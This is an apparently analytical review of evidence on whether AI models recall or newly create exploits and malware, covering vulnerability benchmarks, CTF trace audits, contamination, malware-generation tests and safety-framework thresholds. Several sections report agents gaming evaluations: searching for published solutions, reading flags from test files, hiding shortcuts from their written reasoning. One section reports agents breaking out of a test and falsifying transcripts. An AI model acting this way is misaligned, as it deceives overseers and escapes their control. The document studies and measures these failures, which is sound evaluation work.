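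To measure a success rate, Anthropic had to use known vulnerabilities. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues accept that the model could have drawn on prior knowledge of these flaws, but they don't believe it did, because its exploits for zero-days were just as sophisticated. The argument is reasonable, but most of the zero-day exploits were secret, so readers had to take the comparison on trust.

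Similar evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave two agents a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. No public exploit for it existed. Both agents gained control of the target program's memory and solved most of his challenges in less than an hour. He published the code and raw data, so others can examine how the agents did it. Because he supplied the vulnerability, the experiment tested only whether the agents could exploit it.

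### Results since April 2026

Two newer benchmarks again use known vulnerabilities but make them much harder to exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model did so even once under the same conditions. ExploitGym covers 898 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120.

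All these vulnerabilities were public, so critics could raise the same objection they raised to the GPT-4 study. One reason to doubt that objection is that Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 ExploitGym flags without using the vulnerability it was supposed to exploit. A memorised exploit for the intended vulnerability can't explain those cases, although one for another flaw might.

The public exploits for one V8 vulnerability in ExploitBench worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had privately discussed the approach the model took with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

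If Lee is right, the technique was new, at least to the public record, even though the vulnerability was already known. Most zero-day attacks instead use a familiar technique on a new vulnerability. This case suggests that a test on a known vulnerability can reveal synthesis if an expert knows the published solutions well enough to recognise a different one. But it is only one case, and it depends on one specialist's knowledge of what has been published.

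On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

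Recall of a published attack can't explain how a model found a weakness that nobody had published, but the discovery alone doesn't show how far the model went beyond known mathematics. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods, so outside researchers can't judge whether the models extended a familiar line of attack or devised a new one. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which could mean that their models are capable of similar original work or that they started from the same published results.

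### Known patterns in new bugs

A model that finds a zero-day cannot be recalling that particular bug, but, as in the FreeBSD case, it may have recognised a mistake it had seen elsewhere. In Anthropic's own explanation, Carlini and colleagues attribute the success of language models partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", along with intelligence and thoroughness.

Such a discovery is still not recall, because the model has to read the program, notice the resemblance and check that the flaw is real. This takes more ability when the new bug is less like the old ones. If two programs contain nearly identical code, a simple text search might find the flaw in the second. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had been there since 2010. Human reviewers and researchers' extensive automated tests had missed it, so it was probably not an obvious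 copy of a familiar flaw.

None of these evaluations systematically measured how closely the zero-days resembled published bugs. In a count of zero-days, a near-copy of a published bug counts the same as an unfamiliar one, though the record of a run may sometimes show which earlier bug the model drew on.

A zero-day is a bug that the maintainers don't know about, but the training data may still contain a description of it, perhaps from an obscure forum. Anthropic's argument assumes that it doesn't. That assumption is probably right for most bugs in a set of thousands, but an evaluator who relies on a single discovery has to check it.

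### From finding bugs to writing malware

Finding a vulnerability is a different skill from exploiting it. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding bugs but nearly always failed to exploit them without help. On a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

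The KEX-bench results from Jang and colleagues show the same gap. Without a proof of concept, an agent running GPT-5.4 triggered a kernel fault in 17 of 25 Linux tasks but achieved the required effect in only 5. Counting faults instead of exploits would have made its score more than three times as high.

Writing malware also requires other skills. A worm has to copy itself to new machines, and it may also need to hide from antivirus software or receive commands from its author. None of the tests described here asked a model to build such a program. Success on zero-days is therefore good evidence that a model can produce a new way into a computer, but much weaker evidence that it can design the rest of a worm.

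A model can show either ability without the other. One that finds a new vulnerability might still use the catalogued worm to carry the exploit, so its program would be part synthesis and part recall. A model that fails every zero-day test may still have written its worm without copying, because much of a worm is ordinary code for handling files and networks, which a model can write well without being able to find new bugs.

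## Checking how a model reached its answer

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, an agent may get the right answer by attacking the target as intended, remembering the flag from training, looking up a published solution, guessing, or finding the flag in a file that the organisers forgot to remove. A grader that only checks whether the submitted string matches the flag gives full marks in every case.

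The trace, a record of the agent's actions and observations, can distinguish recall from new work in some cases. If the target returned the flag after a working attack, the agent did not need to remember it. If the flag appeared in the agent's reasoning but the agent had never reached the target, the flag must have come from somewhere other than the target.

### How CTF-ABACUS reads a trace

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, built an auditing system called CTF-ABACUS. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks. For each attempt, the system works through four steps:

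1. It arranges the agent's actions in order of time and pairs each one with what the agent saw in response.
2. It labels each action with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a technique, taken where possible from published security standards.
3. It finds the first place where the flag appears, and records whether the flag came from the test environment, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning.
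4. It looks for the first action that genuinely exploited the target.

The third step is a mechanical search, but the fourth needs judgement because CTF-ABACUS has no reference solution to compare with. If the flag came from the target after a genuine exploit, the attempt counts as a genuine solve. If the flag came from the target without one, the system records an "undemonstrated exploit". People then read every case in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

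Two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged each attempt separately, so that neither could favour its own family unnoticed. Security researchers also re-judged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine solves and 86.7% of its verdicts of undemonstrated exploits. These percentages imply that only 15 or 30 of the cases were undemonstrated exploits, so the true rate of agreement on them could plausibly be as low as 70%.

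### Where 1,056 flags came from

The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,388 usable attempts. The table shows where the flags came from, with some counts calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Exposed by the test environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
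| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, the reviewers classed 115 as derived, meaning the agent worked out the flag without running anything that displayed it. They classed nine as recalled and the other three as leaked, guessed or unclear.

Recall of the flag itself was therefore rare, at fewer than one in a hundred. That is some reassurance about CTF scores, but a flag is an arbitrary string, so a model may recall how to solve a challenge more easily than it recalls the flag.

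The share of flags backed by a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. When Milner and colleagues counted only those flags, the models' scores fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These drops must be percentage points of all attempts, because the 286 flags that no longer counted make up 27% of the flags but 21% of the attempts. The correlation between the old and new rankings of the models was only 0.60. Small differences could have caused this, because there were only six models and their scores fell by similar amounts.

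The same challenge often gave different results for different models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had a mixture of demonstrated and undemonstrated solutions. In two others, all six models recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack. One of these challenges exposed the flag, but every model derived it in the other, so discarding both would discard six solutions that involved real reasoning.

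### Why a keyword search fails

Milner and colleagues also tried a much simpler detector, which finds the command that first produced the flag and classifies it by keywords. It scored an F1 of 0.28 out of 1, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are right and $S$ is the share of the target cases that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

The detector raised an alarm for 29.0% of the 286 flags without a demonstrated exploit, or about 83. It also raised one for 28.2% of the 770 flags with a demonstrated exploit, or about 217. Only about 83 of the 300 alarms were right, so precision ($P$) is 0.28, sensitivity ($S$) is 0.29 and F1 is 0.28.

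Choosing flags at random would have done about as well, since 27% of all flags had no demonstrated exploit. A detector that raised an alarm for every flag would have scored a higher F1, 0.43, without distinguishing between cases. The two alarm rates, 29.0% and 28.2%, therefore show the failure more clearly than the F1 score does.

The detector fails because the same command can be legitimate analysis or a shortcut. Listing the readable text in a program is a normal way to study it, but it also reveals the answer if the organisers left the flag in that text. To tell which happened, an auditor has to know what the agent did before running the command and what the command returned.

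### What a genuine solve can hide

An evaluator who treated every "undemonstrated" flag as memorised would usually be wrong, because the test environment exposed 151 flags, while the agents recalled nine. Milner and colleagues concede that on trivial challenges even a human reviewer can mistake a real exploit for a shortcut.

If an agent remembers a published walkthrough and carries out its steps, CTF-ABACUS counts a genuine solve, because the target returns the flag after a real attack. This error matters more for telling recall from synthesis than the opposite one. The 770 demonstrated exploits show that the agents could carry out the attacks, but an unknown number of them may have followed a remembered plan.

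Both of the paper's detailed examples of shortcuts come from runs in which something had broken. In one, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In the other, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. If the download had worked, the first agent might have used the same memory to carry out the intended solution, and the trace would have looked genuine.

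The 115 derived flags are also less certain than the rest. The experts' agreement rates cover genuine solves and undemonstrated exploits, but not derived flags. A model that remembers an answer can still write a plausible derivation of it.

### Asking for the flag without the challenge

It is easier to test whether a model remembers a flag when the model has no other way to find it. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver has to work out what a compiled program does, but withheld the programs and all tools. Claude Opus 4.7 produced exact matches for 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, the easier of two benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Codex produced none. No model produced a complete flag for the harder NYU CTF challenges.

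The researchers also counted partial matches of at least four consecutive characters, which raised the picoCTF figures to between 18.5% and 25.9%. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memory because a model can guess part of a flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents often tried to guess flags by combining words and clues from the task. None of those guesses was completely right, but matching four consecutive characters is much easier than matching a whole flag.

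In a second test, Benkraouda and colleagues renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, then reran each model on the ones it had solved. Success rates fell by no more than 5 percentage points on picoCTF, but by 7.7 to 30 points on the NYU challenges. They conclude that the models use both memory and genuine analysis.

The size of the drops does not fit that explanation well, because success fell most on the benchmark where the models had shown almost no memory of the flags. Chance is a plausible alternative. The researchers selected challenges that a model had solved once and then gave it one attempt at the changed version, and some of those attempts would probably have failed even with the original wording. The more useful result is that the models still solved most of the changed challenges, so they did not usually depend on recognising a challenge's name or description, though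 they may still have recognised the program.

### Answers acquired during the test

A model can also pick up the answer after the test has begun. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate this from four kinds of contamination that reach a model through its training data. They call it acquired contamination and divide it into three levels:

- The answer is already in the test environment.
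- The agent retrieves it from the web.
- The agent gets it by breaking out of the environment.

CAISI's logs contain examples of the first two. Agents found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file, and GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 downloaded flags or walkthroughs from the web. A search can also help without returning the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes among results that only identify the benchmark, results that supply a question's background, and results that contain the answer.

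Acquired contamination happens during a particular run, so even the creators of a private or recent benchmark cannot guarantee in advance that later scores will be free of it. The evaluator has to report what the agent could access and whether anyone checked the trace. Angulo and colleagues looked for this information in 21 documents about evaluations in which the model could acquire answers, and only one reported it fully. The category needs a clearer definition, since the two people who coded the documents often disagreed about whether it applied.

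One precaution is to block websites that contain the answers. OpenAI trained an internal version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to estimate what a malicious user could achieve (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The model's browsing tool filtered out any website that contained the test challenges' solutions or source code. For some biology tests, OpenAI also ran a classifier over the browsing records and manually reviewed every run the classifier flagged.

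A block list covers only the sites its compilers know about. It also can't stop a model from using what it has already memorised, and a model could have memorised OpenAI's test challenges because they were public. OpenAI omitted this version's results on college-level challenges because it had trained the model on those challenges.

### How much to take off a score

In CTFusion, a search tool nearly doubled an agent's success on old challenges, but it is less clear how much of a score to discount for web access. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and ran them on 23 challenges from Cybench, a widely used CTF benchmark. In 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%), the agent had searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's own files. Counting those runs as failures lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%.

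An earlier audit, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reported that cheating had produced a solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. The newer figure from Kouremetis and colleagues, also as a share of all attempts, is 15.4%. The difference is partly due to definitions, since Hamin and Edelman counted only solutions that resulted from cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues also excluded runs in which the agent searched for a solution and found nothing useful. The newer study also tested more recent models and gave them a search tool.

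A model that took a shortcut in an excluded run might have solved the challenge without it. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges, 8 of them without cheating. When the researchers told it not to look for the flag or a solution, it solved 20, all without detected cheating. With a sterner warning, it solved 14. Single runs vary by about four challenges, which is less than the gap between 14 and 8.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, offer a better measure of inflation. They require evidence that the test exposed an answer, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. They then compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut:

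$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

The Cybench experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. The models' average score with free use of the web was 6 to 7 percentage points higher than their cheating-free scores under the two warnings. Discounting the suspect runs had suggested that the score was inflated by 15 points. The smaller figure is probably more accurate, although it depends on the auditors having caught the cheating that continued despite the warnings.

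In one case that Shao and colleagues audited, the agent may have remembered its answer. The task was to find an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a published optimal design, and the trace contained no sign of a search for one. The auditors identified the shortcut because they knew the design was public, and they might otherwise have mistaken it for a brilliant solution.

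*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the environment, even though some people count a successful shortcut as a capability too. Real attackers can use the web, so an agent that finds a published exploit for an N-day may be dangerous. But that skill doesn't help with a zero-day that nobody has written about. *ExploitGym* requires both a captured flag and a favourable verdict from a judge model, which reads the full trace to check that the agent used the intended vulnerability.

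### When the trace is unreliable

An agent's written reasoning is often a poor guide to what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models often took a forbidden shortcut without any reasoning about it. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A model may likewise recall old code without mentioning it, so reasoning that names no source is weak evidence that the model composed the code itself.

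The actions are better evidence, but reviewers can miss them. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a pattern search and human review. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models are given the intended solution and score each transcript. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published results and still treats its detection rates as lower bounds.

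A capable agent may also falsify the record of its actions. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later found falsified entries in some of the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators need separate monitoring from outside the test environment, because a system that has broken out can alter the evidence of its escape.

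Even a complete and accurate trace is less useful for finding the origin of a worm than the origin of a flag, because a worm has no secret string whose first appearance an auditor can look up. If the trace showed that the agent downloaded old malware and edited it, the origin would be clear. If the agent downloaded nothing, it could still have reproduced the worm from memory. Long stretches of testing and repair would show that the agent can program, but they wouldn't rule out recall, because remembered code often needs repair too.

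## Judging how much harm recalled malware could add

An evaluator who has established that a code model copied its worm from the catalogued one knows how the model's code relates to earlier code, but not whether the copy is dangerous. The added harm depends on the attacker, and on what that person can do with the model that they couldn't do without it, or could do only more slowly or at greater expense.

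A known exploit that a model recalls can do more harm than a new worm it invents, if the exploit still works on thousands of unpatched machines and the worm crashes on every real one.

### What an attacker could do without the model

The case for worrying little about recall is that anyone can download the source code of thousands of malicious programs from GitHub. If a model repeats one of them, the attacker gets nothing they couldn't have found with a search engine. A developer that blocked the output would inconvenience legitimate researchers while the original stayed online.

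This argument applies to an attacker who can already find, compile and run the program. Someone without those skills gets little from downloading it. Old malicious code may not compile on a current machine or may depend on a server that no longer exists. A model can explain what the code does, work out why it fails and adapt it to a new target. This help can matter even if the finished program isn't original.

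An experiment at the security company Trend Micro gives some support to both sides. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reconstruct parts of an espionage group's toolkit from Trend Micro's published analysis of it. The result resembled the original to the extent that the analysis had described it. The model produced code from a description, which a search engine can't do. But the code was unfinished, and Flores and colleagues concluded that turning it into a working tool still took expertise. They report no comparison with a programmer working from the same analysis, so we don't know how much the model contributed.

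A controlled experiment can measure that contribution. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same test network from a computer running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with many standard attack tools. One person in each pair could also use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each verified finding earned 1 to 8 points, depending on severity.

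| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Both groups had the public tools that come with Kali, so the difference is evidence against the claim that a model adds nothing to what people can download. Yu and colleagues did not check whether the model had recalled any of its attacks, and the scores would have been the same either way.

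The benefit varied between people. The highest scorer worked without a model, and the averages don't show how much a beginner would gain. Yu and colleagues also ran the model once on its own. It scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but never got into the internal network. In this experiment, getting into that network seems to have depended on both the person and the model.

### Why antivirus detection cannot measure novelty

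Most benchmarks of malicious code ask a model for harmful programs and grade what it returns, with no comparison group. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early example, RedCode-Gen, in *RedCode*. To build it, they chose 11 well-studied families of real malware, sorted them into eight categories such as ransomware and rootkits, and wrote 20 prompts for each category with help from GPT-4. Each of the 160 prompts described a Python function for the model to complete.

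Guo and colleagues graded the answers in three ways. GPT-4 judged whether the code included everything the description asked for, a compiler checked whether it ran, and VirusTotal showed whether any antivirus product recognised it as malicious. These are some of the results for models that could revise their code after seeing feedback:

| Model | Accuracy according to the judge | Flagged on VirusTotal |
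|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 | 66.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The highest detection rate was 5.6%, or nine of 160 programs. Guo and colleagues took the low rates as a sign that the models' code was much less malicious than human-written malware. That is possible, since many of the programs were short functions that may have done little harm. But the judge rated most of the code from three of these models accurate, and antivirus products would also miss effective malware that was new to them.

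Antivirus products rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already examined. If one model reproduced a catalogued worm exactly, many scanners would probably flag it. Fewer would flag a new worm written by another model, even if it did the same damage. A benchmark that scores models by detection, as RedCode-Gen does, would therefore give the first model the higher score, although the second had shown more ability.

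Detection doesn't prove recall either, because some antivirus products look for suspicious behaviour or general features of malicious code and can flag a program that no one has seen before. The judge's score also can't show whether code is new, since a memorised function and a newly written one can both include everything in the description.

Claude Opus refused 96.9% of the requests, so its 3.1% accuracy reflects how rarely it complied and is almost no evidence of what it could have written.

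RedCode-Gen offers some evidence about repair. When models could revise their code, DeepSeekCoder's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 79.4% and Mistral-7B's from 46.3% to 75.3%. However, the feedback included the judge's score and comments, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the code to the judge's scoring. A real attacker would not have this judge.

### What later benchmarks changed

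Later benchmarks added many more prompts, longer conversations and agents that work through a task in several steps. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of malicious-code prompts, including RedCode. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and categorize malware differently. None reports a standard measure of whether judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Young and Moody therefore warn against comparing refusal rates across collections.

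All 13 collections test whether a model refuses, which is useful to a developer checking its safeguards. But a refusal rate doesn't measure originality or added harm. It doesn't show how much malware the model has memorised, or whether any attacker could have found the same code in a minute.

Other researchers began to grade programs by what they do. *MalGEN* (2025) presents a testbed for generating malware samples and studying their behaviour. It also describes an earlier experiment in which Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce 400 malware variants. Only 211 compiled into working programs, and about 38% of the samples escaped antivirus detection.

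In that experiment, an undetected program was a success for the attacker, but it would have counted as a failure under RedCode-Gen's third test. Small changes to old malware can be enough to escape detection, so a light edit of a program the model had memorised can be more useful to an attacker than the original.

### Matching behaviour in different text

In the June 2026 study of PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, Pianese and colleagues compared model-written malware with real malware. They assembled 817 malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands, each paired with a description in plain English. They fine-tuned four small open models on most of the collection and tested them on 236 descriptions whose code they had held back.

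To compare the text, the researchers used three measures of overlap in characters, words and sequences of tokens. To compare behaviour, they ran each generated script and its original in an isolated Windows machine and recorded which public detection rules each one triggered. A rule might respond, for example, to a program that changes certain system settings. They then calculated the Jaccard index

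$$J = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G \cup T|}$$

where *G* is the set of rules that the generated script triggered and *T* is the set that the original triggered. If each script triggers four rules and they have three in common, the two sets contain five different rules in all, and *J* is 3/5, or 60%.

The researchers could make this comparison for only 212 of the originals, because the other 24 triggered no rules. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-Coder, had a median overlap of 84.5% and exact matches for 48.4% of its scripts. The other three models had exact matches for 30.8% to 46.6%. When the team compressed the best model to run on cheaper hardware, its share of exact matches fell to 35.9%.

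The behavioural match is less impressive than it looks, because two scripts can trigger the same rule while doing different things, and a script that triggers only one rule is easy to match. The headline figures also combine results for full scripts and one-line commands. The test set contained 15% of the full scripts (about 123) and 10% of the one-line commands (about 113), so nearly half of it was single commands.

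The models may have seen some of the test scripts in pretraining, although Pianese and colleagues call this risk "mathematically negligible". They argue that the material was unlike anything in public training data because they had manually removed the disguises that malware authors add to their code and had written new descriptions. But their tools had flagged only about a quarter of the raw scripts as disguised. The rest may have been online in much the same form for years, since the team's sources included public GitHub collections and well-known attack toolkits. Holding back the test scripts kept them out of the fine-tuning data, but not out of the data other companies had already used to train the models.

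There is some evidence against memorisation. In preliminary trials, the models wrote poor PowerShell malware before fine-tuning, which suggests they couldn't simply reproduce what they had seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning may have taught them PowerShell, or it may have made code they had already memorised easier to reproduce.

Functional memorisation remains possible even though the generated text often differed from the originals. The matching behaviour also doesn't show much originality, because the descriptions listed each script's operations in order and named the parts of Windows involved, and each step corresponded to one or a few lines of code. The malware's author had devised the plan and the researchers had written it down, so the model only had to translate it into PowerShell, which takes programming skill but much less than designing an attack.

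The detailed descriptions also limit what the study shows about added harm. Someone who can describe an attack step by step already understands it and could perhaps have written the script without a model. An unskilled attacker would make a much vaguer request, and the study did not test how well the models respond to such requests.

### AI-linked malware in real attacks

Evidence from real attacks avoids the artificial conditions of a benchmark, but investigators usually have to guess how the attacker wrote the code. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on the company's customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with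 an AI product's name on it.

Unit 42 included any sample in which AI played a part in the program, its delivery or its branding, so the 3% is not the success rate of AI-written malware. One of the 12 was a malicious file that attackers distributed alongside AI-themed bait, and SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* notes that its behaviour did not depend on AI. The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 gives no evidence that a model wrote it.

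The best candidate for AI-written code was FunkSec, a family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). It accounted for most of the 12 samples, although Unit 42 counts seven variants in its text and lists eight files. Unit 42 relied on other researchers' judgement that a model had written part of the code, and added that seven versions in six days suggested help from a model. The pace is weak evidence, because a programmer can produce seven versions in an afternoon by changing a few settings and recompiling, and Unit 42 doesn't say how much the versions differed.

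Unit 42 may also have missed successful attacks. It searched for the hashes of 405 known files, and changing a single character gives a file a different hash. If an attacker had a model write a new version for each victim, the search would have missed those versions. The customer records ended in June 2025, 14 months before publication, so they don't cover attacks made with the much stronger models of 2026.

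The security company Huntress found a script of exactly this one-off kind after an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The attacker had used it to map the users and computers on a company's network. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls the script "undeniably AI-generated" on the basis of several features:

- Its title announced that it was "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", as if the attacker had kept returning errors to a chatbot until the script ran.
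- It still contained a made-up server name that the attacker should have replaced.
- It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a human programmer would probably have chosen one or two.
- It printed messages in several colours and produced a neatly formatted report of what it had found.

Any of these could come from a person, since programmers leave placeholders in code they copy from tutorials, and some like coloured text. Together they make a model's involvement likely, but "undeniably" is too strong without a record of the conversation.

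They also do not show whether the model recalled the script or composed it. Huntress states that this script had never existed before, but describes no comparison with earlier ones. A unique file can still contain familiar logic, and mapping a network is a routine task for which many public scripts exist.

Whatever its origin, the script probably helped the attacker, because security products immediately recognise the standard tools for this job, while a one-off script has no known hash or signature. The rest of the attack was conventional, and Huntress stresses that AI had not fundamentally changed how attacks work. The attacker got in with stolen credentials and later used existing tools, so the model contributed to one stage of an intrusion that might have succeeded without it.

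Records of what attackers asked their models are much better evidence than coding style. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs of attackers' prompts to Claude Code, Gemini and similar tools, which Cisco's Talos security team had collected from the attackers' own computers. A log can show that a model took part, and may show whether the attacker gave it old code to modify, but it can't show what the model had memorised.

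By late 2026, attackers were also using AI to run existing tools. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to automate intrusions across several platforms. Comparing such an agent's code with known malware would reveal little about the danger, because the agent's contribution is operating the tools.

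### How dangerous known flaws can be

In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Attackers can do enormous damage with a vulnerability that is already public, and the patch itself helps them by showing what was wrong.

Turning a security patch into an exploit used to take expertise that few people had. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more to appear. They gave models recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel, but no internet access, and recorded how many of the flaws each model could trigger and exploit.

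| | Firefox (18 patches) | Windows (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview triggered the flaw | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 triggered the flaw | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. For the Firefox flaws in the test, fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they became public. An attacker with such a model could therefore have had a working exploit long before most users could install the update.

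Microsoft disclosed all 21 Windows vulnerabilities after the tested models' knowledge cut-offs, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised exploits for them. An evaluator who treated every exploit for an already disclosed (N-day) vulnerability as recall would dismiss eight working attacks on Windows that the model had to develop from the patches.

Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. Specialists had prepared the test machines and analysis tools, and no unskilled person took part.

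The Firefox test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on its public models. An attacker would still have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, $2,000 is much less than weeks of an expert's time would cost, and the model removes what Xiao and colleagues describe as the main bottleneck.

Recall is more dangerous where people patch slowly. Some medical devices and industrial control systems can install updates only during fixed maintenance periods, or only when the manufacturer provides them. If such a machine stays vulnerable for years, a working exploit may be published and enter a model's training data in the meantime. A model that can recall the exploit and help an unskilled attacker run it could then do serious harm without writing anything new.

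## Applying the distinction to cyber capability thresholds

How a developer should respond to such a model depends on the wording of its safety policy. Recalled code can matter a great deal if the policy's thresholds are based on effects, such as making attacks cheaper or putting them within reach of unskilled people, but it may not matter at all if they cover only new vulnerabilities or new kinds of attack.

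### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three cyber tiers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold. Several of the thresholds refer to hardened targets, meaning systems that have been strengthened against attack.

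| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Must anything be new? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: exploits | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention | Yes, the vulnerabilities |
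| OpenAI, Critical: strategies | Devise and carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Yes, the strategies |
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Give help equal to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | No |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Give small organisations substantial help, in the ways listed under High | Unclear, because only the examples mention novelty |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | The same as Critical | Yes |
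| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |

None of these thresholds mentions memorisation. OpenAI can take some account of it when judging test results, because it also considers how sound the tests were.

OpenAI requires novelty at the Critical level because it considers new operations "unpredictable and scarce" and generally the most serious threat. At the High level, it describes the danger as a larger volume of existing attacks, so High is mainly about scale. But in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a model reaches High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention zero-days at this level.

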